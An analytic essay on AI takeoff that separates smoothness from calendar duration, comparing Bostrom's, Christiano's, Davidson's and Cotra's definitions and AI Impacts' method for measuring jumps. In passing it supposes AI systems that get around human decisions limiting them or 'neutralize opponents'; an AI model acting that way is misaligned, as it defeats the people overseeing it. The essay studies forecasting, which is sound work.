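# Smooth is not the same as slow: continuity and calendar speed in AI takeoff

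## The two meanings of "slow takeoff"

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. People concerned about the risks of AI have argued since at least 2008 about how that transition would go, mostly in terms of "slow takeoff" against "fast takeoff". Some writers call a takeoff slow when it lasts decades or more. Others call it slow when AI improves gradually, without sudden leaps, however long the process takes. Someone who predicts a slow takeoff may therefore expect it to last thirty years or only eighteen months.

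The passage begins at artificial general intelligence (AGI) and ends at superintelligence. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes definitions of both from Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. AGI is AI that can perform about 100 percent of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Superintelligence is AI that very significantly surpasses humans at about 100 percent of cognitive tasks. Both definitions cover only cognitive tasks. Alexander gives plumbing as an example of work they leave out, since an AI without a robot to control couldn't fix a pipe, however intelligent it was.

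The argument that the distance between the two would close quickly goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Matthew Barnett quotes in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019). A machine that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines, so it can design a machine better than itself, which can then design a better one still. The current version of the argument starts earlier, with automated AI research, meaning AI systems that design, code and test better AI systems. In 2023 Alexander gave the example of a programming assistant that does perhaps 1 percent of the work of creating the next AI. A later system might do 5 percent, or 50. AGI could by definition do all of it, and it would work faster than people do, in millions of copies. As the share goes up, AI progress increasingly speeds up further AI progress, and the late stages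 take much less time than the early ones. The share could rise one percentage point at a time, without any leap, and the last stretch could still be short.

### Bostrom's durations

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of a "slow" takeoff as one that takes a long time. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, describes his question as how long it will take to get from a human-level general machine intelligence to a radically superintelligent one. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. These categories don't cover a takeoff of three weeks. He classifies takeoffs by duration because the time available determines which responses are feasible. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, finds these durations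 in line with common usage but adds that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened at all are generally ambiguous.

Bostrom's labels don't indicate the shape of the rise, and his own model shows why they couldn't. In it, the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). A takeoff can be fast because optimization power climbs as the AI itself supplies more and more of it. Past the point Bostrom calls the "crossover", the system's own actions mainly drive its further improvement, and the resulting feedback loop can be steep without having a break anywhere. A takeoff can also be fast because recalcitrance collapses when someone finds the last missing insight, which looks much more like a jump. Bostrom would call either process fast if it ran its course in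 two days. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, though he could not exclude a slow one.

### Christiano's doublings

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different test in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, with the same condition for eight years and two years, and so on. The test depends on the order in which the world economy reaches these growth rates and does not refer to AGI or superintelligence.

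Even a slow takeoff would involve much faster economic growth than today's. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, or a little under 3 percent growth a year. Doubling in four years means growing 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year means growing 100 percent. Christiano claims the world will pass through something like the 19 percent stage before it reaches the 100 percent stage. His main reason is that before people build something impressive, they could usually have built a slightly less impressive version that was already worth a lot. Slow takeoff in this sense means that weaker AI systems transform the economy before superintelligence arrives, however quickly that happens.

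*A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with a simple model in which AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output, because total output then goes from two to four times human output. Over the four years before that, AI output rises from about 1 percent to 100 percent of human output, which together with ordinary human growth is enough to double the total. The path therefore counts as slow by Christiano's test, even though AI goes from about 1 percent to half of the world economy in four years.

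Christiano's definition depends on calendar time as well as smoothness, although people have used it, roughly, to measure smoothness and Bostrom's to measure time. On the natural reading, the four-year interval ends before the one-year interval begins, so a slow takeoff needs at least five years of economic run-up. A takeoff could be smooth in capability and still not count as slow. For example, AI might improve in small, even steps for ten months inside a company that sells nothing until the end. If world output then doubles within a year, with no four-year doubling before it, the takeoff is "fast" by Christiano's definition, although no single step in capability was large.

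The definition can also fail in the opposite direction if one quotes only its main sentence, as people often do. Suppose output grows at today's pace of 3 percent a year for three years, then by 85 percent in the fourth and 100 percent in the fifth. Output doubles over the first four years and again in the fifth, so the path counts as slow, even though annual growth jumped from 3 percent to 85 percent between the third year and the fourth. The clause about eight years and two years excludes this path, because output doubles within two years with no eight-year doubling before that. Most of the smoothness in Christiano's definition comes from this clause.

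### Three quantities and four pairings

It helps to drop the word "slow" for a moment and list what people might be talking about.

- The **timeline** is the calendar time from today until takeoff starts, or until some named level of AI arrives.
- The **takeoff duration** is the calendar time between the start and the end of takeoff.
- **Smoothness** is the absence of large jumps, where a jump is a gain in one step that is large compared with the trend before it. It has no unit of time.

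Someone can expect AGI in three years followed by a twenty-year takeoff, or AGI in forty years followed by a one-week takeoff. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* takes a position in its title on when AGI arrives, how long takeoff lasts, and whether it is continuous. It notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, usually says just "slow takeoff", and guesses that he means slow and continuous.

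People who distinguish duration from smoothness still disagree about how long a slow takeoff lasts. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, treats speed and continuity as separate factors and describes continuity as a measure of surprise. But its slow takeoff unfolds over months or years, which Bostrom calls a moderate takeoff.

Smoothness and duration give four pairings, and each of them describes a world one can imagine in some detail.

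A takeoff can be smooth and still be over in months. In one such scenario, companies all over the world buy AI services for several years, and output doubles in four years, while AI developers hand more and more of their own research to their models. After AGI, new versions come every few weeks, then every few days. Each is only a little better than the last, and rival developers stay close together. Ten months later, the newest systems are superintelligent. Barnett offers a milder precedent in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*. In 2014, generative adversarial networks produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photorealistic ones. Researchers made minor improvements and used more computation in each paper along the way, and no project leapt ahead.

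A takeoff could be smooth and take decades. In this scenario, AI reaches the level of a human professional, and thousands of firms then improve it piecemeal for thirty years, with each invention building on the last. This is close to what the economist Robin Hanson expected when he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008. He had in mind something like the Industrial Revolution, which changed the world without industrialization happening at any single moment.

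A takeoff can be abrupt and over in months. For example, a single laboratory finds a method that everyone else has missed. Its system goes in one step from the level of a competent researcher to well beyond the best, and three more months of work complete the takeoff. The economy looks ordinary beforehand. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a takeoff of this type, lasting between a few hours and a few years depending on when one starts counting.

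A takeoff could be abrupt and still take decades. In one scenario, the first AGI costs so much to run that only a handful of copies exist, and for fifteen years hardly anything improves. Then a new training method makes the systems far more able and a thousand times cheaper in one step. Firms put copies everywhere, and world output doubles within a year. Further gains depend on slow physical experiments and new chip factories, so superintelligence takes another fifteen years to arrive, again through one large advance.

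| Takeoff | From AGI to superintelligence | Bostrom's label | Christiano's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, months | 10 months | moderate | slow |
| Smooth, decades | 30 years | slow | slow |
| Abrupt, months | 3 months | moderate | fast |
| Abrupt, decades | 30 years | slow | fast |

(The last column assumes that in the thirty-year smooth case growth also speeds up by degrees, and that in the three-month case output doubles within a year of the breakthrough.)

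Writers on takeoff rarely discuss the abrupt and long case, though the textbook chapter does include a sketch of a slow discontinuous curve. It is probably the least likely of the four if AGI really can do all AI research, because something would have to hold up millions of tireless researchers during the long plateaus. Economic history does have something like it, though. Kokotajlo applied Christiano's four-to-one ratio to estimates of world output going back to prehistory, looking for doublings in *n* years with no earlier doubling in as few as 4*n* years. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled in as few as four thousand. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no record of an earlier doubling in as few as 24,000 years, although the data for that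 period are sparse. Both doublings were too abrupt to count as slow takeoffs by Christiano's ratio, even though they took millennia.

The positions in the 2008 debate also suggest how "slow" came to mean both smooth and long. Hanson expected a smooth takeoff over decades, and Yudkowsky expected an abrupt one that might take hours. As long as the best-known disputants disagreed about both smoothness and duration, "slow" and "fast" were enough to tell their positions apart, and nobody had to say which of the two the words referred to.

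### How the mix-up came to light

Alexander himself shifts from one sense to the other. In Astral Codex Ten's account of Christiano's dispute with Yudkowsky, he described slow takeoff as a gradual exponential curve, then reasoned that there would be time to prepare, to test AIs slightly below human level and to bring governments on board. A gradual curve does produce AIs slightly below human level, but it could pass through that stage in too few months for anyone to test them and then persuade a government.

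Alexander corrected himself in 2023, after reading Davidson's model of takeoff. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the face of Mount Everest is gradual and continuous, with each point only a little higher or lower than the points a millimeter away, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it. Davidson considered "slow takeoff" a misnomer for what he was modeling, a continuous rise over about three years from AI that can do 20 percent of jobs to AI that can do all of them. Alexander said he had used the misnomer himself, and offered his summary of Davidson's forecast as penance.

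Barnett had made much the same point in 2019, writing that continuous does not necessarily mean slow. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), he reported that when he asked people what they meant by slow or fast takeoff, they often gave a quite different answer from the one he had assumed. The confusion persisted, and in 2024 Raemon, who writes on the forum LessWrong, complained about it in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. He wrote that for years he had understood "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes more calendar time. He thought that Christiano had popularized the term, and that people linked the two ideas because Christiano happened to expect a takeoff that was both smoother and later. Raemon weakly expected smooth takeoffs to be quicker on average. He thought people on the forum had already wasted a great deal of time because of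 the word, and that policymakers who were just starting to pay attention would predictably take it to mean that they had longer to wait.

His worry seems justified, and his own post supports it, perhaps unintentionally. He says that a takeoff that takes longer in calendar time is now more often called "long timelines". But timelines measure the time from now until takeoff starts, not how long takeoff lasts. A government that takes "slow" to mean "later" will misjudge when takeoff will start, while one that takes it to mean "longer" will misjudge how much time it will have once takeoff is under way. A commenter on the post had understood it to mean "longer". He thought slow takeoff had been a reason for optimism, because people would have time to fix things as AIs gradually became more powerful.

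That optimism needs a figure for how long the gradual part lasts, and smoothness alone fixes no number of months.

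## Identifying what a claim measures, against what, and between which points

To work out how many months a takeoff claim implies, or even whether it implies a jump, a reader must be able to sketch its graph. This requires knowing which quantity is on the vertical axis, what the horizontal axis measures, and where on the curve takeoff starts and ends. People often leave one of these out. A claim such as "takeoff will be gradual" can then be true of one graph and false of another, even though both describe the same events.

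### The quantity

The dozen or so definitions that Barnett collected in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* concern different things. Bostrom's definition and Barnett's own "continuous takeoff" are about the capability of AI systems. So is the older idea of accelerating change, associated with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in which capability follows a smooth exponential curve. Christiano's definition is about the growth of world output, as is the position Barnett calls "no takeoff", that AI will never push growth to a very high rate, perhaps above 30 percent a year. Tobias Baumann proposed tracking the share of the world's economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems.

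Some of the definitions concern how evenly capability is spread. In Yudkowsky's "hard" takeoff, a single system outstrips the rest of the world's ability to control it. Hanson denied that any project or small set of projects would get that far ahead, so people count him on the slow side. But Barnett points out that Hanson did not expect growth to be slow. In a paper on the economics of machine intelligence, Hanson argued that machine intelligence could make output double on a timescale of months. His disagreement with Yudkowsky about how far one project could pull ahead is therefore separate from the question of how long takeoff would last.

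Most claims a reader will meet are about capability, economic output or physical technology, and these can rise at quite different times.

World output has the advantage that statisticians already measure it. But Kokotajlo has argued that it is a poor guide to takeoff because it responds to advances in AI only after a lag. He is concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and he thinks this could come years before growth picks up. To speed up the whole world economy, firms would have to design and test new products, build factories for them and compete with established businesses. The AI would also have to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for that, but a political faction that wants a brilliant strategist might still pay for it.

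Kokotajlo describes two scenarios in which Christiano's growth test is misleading. In the first, new products take years to spread, so growth stays at 3 percent a year while AI improves by visible steps and everyone becomes alarmed. By the time robots and self-driving cars are common enough to affect output, far more powerful systems exist, and growth goes from 3 percent to 300 percent without stopping at 30. The test classifies this takeoff as fast, although people watching AI itself had years of notice. In the second, a government requisitions the country's major computing centers and builds a human-level AGI in one great push. The AGI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, too much to transform the economy soon, but it is clever enough to neutralize its opponents quickly. Output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the test classifies this takeoff as slow.

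Kokotajlo also appealed to history, noting that Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, while growth in world output only really picked up around 1850. A commenter replied that growth in the leading countries was already extraordinary by 1700. The population of the United Kingdom grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries. If the world's population had grown at even the lower rate from 5000 BC to 1000 AD, it would have increased 4,000-fold, whereas the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, and said the industrial revolution now seemed to support his argument less than he had thought. That seems right, but his argument about deployment lags doesn't depend on what happened before 1700, and I. J.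 Good's feedback loop gives a reason to expect the lags to matter more as AI progress speeds up.

Kokotajlo's replacement is less convincing. He would call a takeoff slow to the extent that certain conditions hold before the point of no return: small failures give warning of large ones, AI systems are diverse, many people are worried, several projects compete, and the world has already become strange. He grants that this definition lacks precise criteria. A bigger problem is that it defines a slow takeoff by the consequences people hope it would have. If a takeoff counts as slow partly because there are warnings, then "a slow takeoff would give us warnings" is hardly a prediction.

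Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff, which is how quickly AI capabilities improve around the time of AGI, from impact takeoff, which is how quickly AI's effect on some part of the world grows. His estimate of three years from 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them is for capability takeoff. It covers the tasks AI could readily automate, whether or not anyone has deployed it to do them. He guessed that actual deployment would take about ten years to go from 20 percent to more than 95 percent of economic tasks, because new technologies usually take a long time to spread, workers and organizations would resist being replaced, and people would hesitate to hand over nearly all decisions to machines.

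Davidson's ten-year figure assumes that AI systems do what people intend. If they don't, he expects impact to rise faster than capability, because human decisions would limit the systems' effects only until the systems found a way around them. Within AI research, he expects impact and capability to stay close together, since developers face few obstacles to using their own systems. A developer might keep its best systems for research and delay selling them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that Bostrom's and Christiano's definitions can diverge in that case.

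Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, prefers to measure takeoff by physical technology. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post from early 2026, she imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the pace of the last two decades, those fields would make in each calendar year.

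On what Cotra calls a classic "fast takeoff" view, AI that fully automates AI research becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, entirely through better software. Physical technology hardly changes during those months. Then the AI takes only months, weeks or days to produce technologies that would have taken human researchers centuries. A graph of physical technology would be nearly flat, then nearly vertical. But Cotra adds in a footnote that a graph of cognitive capability in the same scenario would grow rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029. Two people could therefore correctly describe the scenario in opposite terms if one measured cognitive capability and the other physical technology. Cotra chose physical technology because it better illustrates how takeoff would feel to people outside AI companies.

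On the "slow" view Cotra contrasts with this, AI can't accelerate its own progress much until machines have also taken over the physical work of producing chips and everything else AI needs. Physical technology then starts to speed up before AI can do all the scientists' work, and the transformation takes years. Cotra drew both curves to illustrate people's opinions, so they aren't evidence for either view.

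Cotra measures progress as a rate, and jumps are easier to find in a rate than in a level. Progress could jump from one year's worth per calendar year to a hundred years' worth while the stock of technology rises continuously. The jump from 3 percent growth to 300 percent in Kokotajlo's scenario is also in a rate, and output itself passes through every value on the way up. Anyone who claims that there will or won't be a jump should specify whether they mean the level or the rate.

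### The horizontal axis

Most people put calendar time on the horizontal axis without saying so. Baumann also allowed for "economic time", which adjusts for the rate of economic growth, and "political time", which adjusts for the rate of social change. Some critics of Bostrom's durations would count not months but the work needed to make AI systems safe.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind are unusually explicit about what they measure AI progress against. One of the five assumptions behind their approach to safety, which they call approximate continuity, is that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to these inputs. They expressly assume nothing about how fast capabilities will rise in calendar time, because they also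 find it plausible that AI systems will come to accelerate AI research.

The word "approximate" allows surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. A model should not go from being completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step. Surprises should be rare enough for developers to deal with them at reasonable expense. Sudden gains should also be confined to narrow skills, since a model that improves in only one respect will probably still lack other abilities it needs for real work. For example, a sudden gain in long multiplication would meet this last condition, but a gain of the same size in every skill would not.

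A little calculus makes the role of the axis clearer. Let *C* be capability, *x* the amount of inputs and *t* calendar time. Then

d*C*/d*t* = (d*C*/d*x*) × (d*x*/d*t*).

The first factor on the right is the gain in capability per unit of input. Approximate continuity limits how suddenly that gain can change, but it doesn't limit the second factor, the rate at which inputs arrive. Once AI systems can do machine learning research at expert level, a developer can run many of them and may fit a year's worth of research effort into a week. Capability then rises sharply when plotted against calendar time, though it may continue along the old curve when plotted against research effort. Shah and colleagues see a significant chance that automated research will produce a large jump with respect to time, and argue that their continuity assumption would still hold because the inputs would have accelerated.

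In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper estimated that a lab could multiply its workforce 100,000 times once it had AI that could fully replace its employees. In one hour, the enlarged workforce would put in as many working hours as the original staff would in fifty years, at 2,000 hours a year. Progress would not necessarily speed up as much, because researchers also need to run experiments and wait for the results, and the lab's stock of chips would not suddenly have grown 100,000 times.

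In a footnote to the DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues concede that sufficiently drastic acceleration would have much the same implications as a jump, and they count it as one. Suppose each doubling of inputs has been adding 5 points to a capability score, and the next three doublings add 15, 45 and 135. The curve could still be continuous in the mathematical sense, but anyone who had planned for those three doublings to add 15 points in total would be badly unprepared. The footnote covers only acceleration relative to computation, data and research effort, so acceleration relative to time alone doesn't count, however extreme it is.

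To interpret "relative to inputs", one also has to know which inputs. If the stock of chips stays fixed while automated research effort grows a thousandfold, capability goes almost straight up when plotted against computation alone, but may look unremarkable when plotted against research effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes a definition of "self-sustaining acceleration" in which AI systems are sufficient to accelerate progress without any growth in exogenous inputs, such as human labor and training compute. Plotted against exogenous inputs alone, this process would look like a jump, because capability would rise while those inputs stayed the same. Shah and colleagues include automated research effort among the inputs, so for them the same process can be continuous.

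Their choice is reasonable, but it makes the assumption harder to test. Employees and chips are fairly easy to count, but it is much harder to decide how many human researchers a thousand copies of a model are equal to. An analyst who infers the amount of automated effort from the progress it produced will never find a jump in progress relative to effort, because any sudden gain will look like evidence of more effort. A proper test would need an independent estimate of effort, based for instance on the number of copies, their running time and the share of research tasks they can do.

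In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson first estimates how far AI has to go during takeoff, and then how quickly developers will cover that distance. He measures the distance in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the quality of the software. For example, one unit of computation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. His best guess is that going from 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them takes a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. A critic could accept either that figure or his three-year estimate for covering the distance and still reject the other.

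### The start and the end

The time from today to superintelligence is the timeline to AGI plus the takeoff duration. If two people agree on when superintelligence will arrive, but one dates AGI three years earlier, that person has a timeline three years shorter and a takeoff three years longer, even if they both expect the same events at the same times.

Some definitions of AGI are weak enough for it to have arrived already. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the writer Robin Sloan as saying that AGI is here and that nobody will ever know exactly when it came. The policy analyst Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, which requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence, arguing that the model still couldn't do various useful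 cognitive things that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. If superintelligence arrives in 2031, a takeoff measured from Sloan's AGI will have lasted about five years or more, even if nearly all of the gain came in the final three months.

Cotra thinks this affects the whole debate. She writes that people with the very shortest timelines, of a year or two, tend to be forecasting a milder version of AGI, which makes them seem to expect a longer takeoff than they do. A forecast that combines short timelines with slow takeoff may therefore be a real prediction about AI, or it may result mostly from how the forecaster defines the start of takeoff.

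Defining the start of takeoff by a more demanding milestone makes takeoff shorter, sometimes reducing it to nothing. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra proposes watching for a population of AI systems that could keep itself running and keep copying itself if every human suddenly died. It would need robots, power plants and the whole industry that makes chips. On the fast view in her later post, software becomes vastly superhuman while physical technology has barely changed, so AI might well be superintelligent before it is self-sufficient. A takeoff measured from self-sufficiency to superintelligence would then have a negative duration. The milestone is useful for judging whether AI could do without people, but it is a poor starting point for measuring a takeoff in cognitive ability.

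Even a small change in the end points can change a forecast considerably, as Davidson's probabilities show. They are all conditional on AGI arriving by 2100.

| Takeoff shorter than | From 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks in the world economy | From 20 to 100 percent of AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

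Davidson's view of AI progress is the same in both columns. He expects AI to automate AI research earlier than the rest of the economy, so by the time it can do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks, it is already doing more than 20 percent of AI research, and progress has sped up. Measuring from 20 percent of AI research therefore includes more of the slower early period.

The length of a takeoff depends on where it ends as well as where it starts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a takeoff of 1.5 years. The period starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering, which can happen before AGI, and ends with an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In Barnett's summary, Bostrom's takeoff ends only when a system's intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity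 combined, which could be much later. The 1.5 years may therefore be longer or shorter than Bostrom's takeoff. The estimate also assumes full speed, meaning that a lab divides its computation between uses as it normally would and no regulation slows it down.

Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, suggests replacing the term AGI with more concrete milestones, such as fully automated AI research or AI that is as adaptable as humans. When someone predicts a two-year takeoff, it helps to ask which such milestones mark its start and end, and to write them down before discussing whether two years is right.

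### One curve, read four ways

An invented example shows how much the axis and the end points matter. Suppose a capability score has been rising by 5 points a year while cumulative research effort, human and automated, has been doubling every year, so each doubling of effort has brought 5 points. A step counts as a jump if it brings at least three times the gain expected from the earlier trend.

| Date | Cumulative research effort (January 2027 = 1) | Score | Milestone |
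|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 1 | 50 | weak AGI |
| January 2028 | 2 | 55 | |
| January 2029 | 2.4 | 60 | |
| January 2030 | 4.8 | 65 | |
| January 2031 | 9.5 | 70 | AGI |
| July 2031 | 609 | 100 | superintelligence |

In 2028 investors lose interest, and cumulative effort rises by only about 19 percent, a quarter of a doubling. But a small team finds a better training method, and the score still rises by the usual 5 points. In January 2031 AI systems take over all the research. Effort then doubles every month, and the score rises by 5 points a month until July.

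Someone who counts from weak AGI and uses calendar time will report a takeoff of four and a half years with a jump near the end, when the pace rises twelvefold in early 2031. The year 2028 looks ordinary on this graph. If they keep the same starting point but plot the score against research effort, the jump appears in 2028 instead, when a quarter of a doubling in effort brought four times as many points as the trend predicted. The six months in 2031 are then on trend, at 5 points per doubling.

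Measuring takeoff from AGI excludes both jumps. Takeoff then lasts six months on a calendar, with equal gains each month. Against research effort, it is a smooth climb of 30 points over a 64-fold increase in effort, and its duration can't be calculated without knowing how quickly that effort grew.

| Horizontal axis | From weak AGI to superintelligence | From AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
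| Calendar time | 4.5 years, with a jump in 2031 | 6 months, no jump |
| Cumulative research effort | 609-fold increase, with a jump in 2028 | 64-fold increase, no jump |

The "no jump" in the calendar row holds only if we compare the months of 2031 with one another. If we include the data from before AGI, we see that the first month brought as much progress as the whole previous year, which puts the jump at the start of takeoff.

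## Checking whether progress contains jumps

Checking a claim about jumps requires extending the earlier trend and deciding how large a departure from it counts as a jump. AI Impacts, the group that published Kokotajlo's study of economic doublings, devised a way to do this and applied it to several thousand years of technology. People debating whether AI progress will jump often start from its results. But the method measures jumps in years, so a period of very fast but perfectly even progress can look like a jump.

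### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts (2019) takes the record for some metric, such as the height of the tallest building, and estimates how fast it had been rising. For each new record, the researchers calculate how many years the gain would have taken at that rate, then subtract the years that actually passed:

jump = (gain ÷ earlier gain per year) − years since the last record.

Suppose the height of a country's tallest tower has been rising by 2 meters a year, and ten years after the last record someone builds a tower 60 meters taller. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken thirty years. It took ten, so the jump is twenty years. Catching up after a delay doesn't count as a jump, because the elapsed time is subtracted. If a century passes without progress and then a century's worth arrives at once, the jump is zero.

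A jump is "substantial" if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and "large" if it equals at least a hundred. Many old records are so sparse or noisy that almost any new point would fall off the extrapolated trend, so a researcher also judges whether the trend was clear enough for a departure from it to be meaningful, and calls the jump "robust" if it was.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarizes results for 38 trends. Ten events produced a large, robust jump in at least one of them. The earliest was the Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC. The tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to go from 5 to 13 meters, and the pyramid was 62.5 meters tall. In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph cable put the speed of sending short messages about two thousand years ahead of the trend set by ships. Explosives had become about four times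 as powerful for their weight over a thousand years before nuclear weapons arrived. Nuclear weapons were about two thousand times more powerful again for their weight. Another five events caused robust jumps equivalent to between ten and a hundred years of progress.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained a large, robust jump. The researchers went looking for abrupt cases and offered a bounty for suggestions, so Grace treats the figure as, at best, an upper bound on how often technologies jump. She still concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though not very common. The average trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years.

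AI Impacts (2015) counts 88 jumps of ten years or more, robust or not, on the main page of the investigation, and 73 of them were in "product features" such as the size of ships. Six of the trends measured how well a product does its main job, and these contained two jumps, neither large. Six trends are not many, but general AI capability seems more like a product's overall performance than like the size of a ship. The collection also includes two trends from AI. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so evenly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the line stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that made image recognition much more accurate, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend covered just two years of competition results.

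The same event can be a jump on one metric and unremarkable on another. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liners, which made it a jump of 351 years in the speed of crossing. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could already travel at about the speed of a liner, but it couldn't fly nearly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Once planes had the range, sixteen years of gains in speed affected the Atlantic record all at once. In airspeed records from 1903 to 1976, AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years, in 1956. AI could produce jumps in the same way if it improves steadily at a job but isn't reliable enough to use until it passes some threshold.

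The result also depends on which curve one uses to extend the past trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially, as the researchers usually assume. But the warships they used for comparison fit a hyperbola better, which is a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. On that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. Someone who expects AI progress to follow a hyperbola will find few jumps in it, however fast it gets.

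A trend can also become much steeper without a jump. Around the time of the first jet-propelled vehicles, the land speed record went from rising 1.8 miles an hour each year to rising 164. Measured against linear progress across all the records, the series still has no jump of more than ten years, because the new records came close together. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change of pace somewhere, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace warns that this was a quick observation. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

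Kokotajlo's study for AI Impacts, *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), sets no threshold in years, so it treats jumps in slow and fast economies alike. It found only two exceptions to Christiano's four-to-one ratio, both before 3000 BC, so by this test even the industrial revolution was gradual. The period after 1300 came closest to being another exception, because output doubled within 300 years but had not doubled in the previous 1,200. It doesn't count because output had doubled during the 1,200 years up to 1200, and then declined.

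Both the study's method and its data are rough. Its claim about the period before agriculture rests on an extrapolated doubling time of about 45,000 years, and according to a note from May 2020, the spreadsheet behind the results was temporarily wrong. Still, the study is some evidence that the economy usually speeds up gradually. But one of the two exceptions coincides with the beginning of agriculture, so the other five thousand years shouldn't be very reassuring to someone who expects AI to matter as much as agriculture did.

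### How often one measures

Most research on AI jumps measures them in years, as AI Impacts does. To see the problem with this, suppose a field has progressed at the same pace for decades, and then its research runs twelve times faster for one year because AI systems supply twelve times the usual effort. Each unit of effort brings the same gain as before, and progress is the same in every month of that year.

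| Measurement | What the data contain | Jump by AI Impacts' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end of the year | one step of 12 years' progress | 11 years, which is substantial |
| Every month | twelve steps of 1 year's progress | 11 months per step, far below the threshold |
| Against research effort | 12 times the effort, 12 times the gain | none |

An analyst with yearly data will report a sudden leap, and one with monthly data will report steady progress. Both have applied the rule correctly to the same events. (With monthly data the later steps come out slightly smaller, because each fast month also raises the estimate of the trend.)

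More generally, if progress runs *k* times as fast as before and measurements come every *T* years, each step will show a jump of

(*k* − 1) × *T* years.

A twelvefold acceleration therefore produces a ten-year jump only if the measurements are at least eleven months apart. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that AI is more likely than not to bring at least a century of technological progress within a decade. If that happened at a steady tenfold pace, yearly data would show a 9-year jump each year, which is too small to count as substantial. A single measurement at the end of the decade would show a 90-year jump.

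A report that progress has been smooth is hard to interpret unless it gives the sampling interval. AI companies release new models every few weeks, so progress measured at each release looks smoother than progress measured once a year. It would still look smooth if the whole process sped up and releases came every few days. A better interval is the time someone would need to respond. If a security team takes three months to prepare for a new capability, a year's worth of progress in three months is a jump for that team, even if it arrives in ninety equal steps.

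Barnett's generated faces are a real case of progress that was both smooth and quick. In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, he also said he would have considered it off the trend if someone had produced high-definition video with the same technique in late 2019. Setting a standard in advance like this is good practice, because almost any curve can look smooth to someone who chooses the standard afterwards.

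One objection to the example is that effort in the field had surged. Hardly anyone was trying to generate faces before 2014, so easy gains remained. The number of papers on the technique then went from a few to thousands a year, and computing budgets jumped too, so the faces improved very quickly per year but probably much less quickly per paper. By contrast, researchers have put enormous effort into general AI capability for years. This is a good reason not to treat the faces as a forecast for AI, and Barnett said he had meant them only as an illustration. But automated AI research would also be a surge of effort, which makes the example more relevant than the objection implies.

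### Broad scores and single tasks

Shah and colleagues expect AI progress to meet their three conditions: surprises should not be too large, too frequent or too general. They support this with a general argument and with results from language models, nearly all released before 2025.

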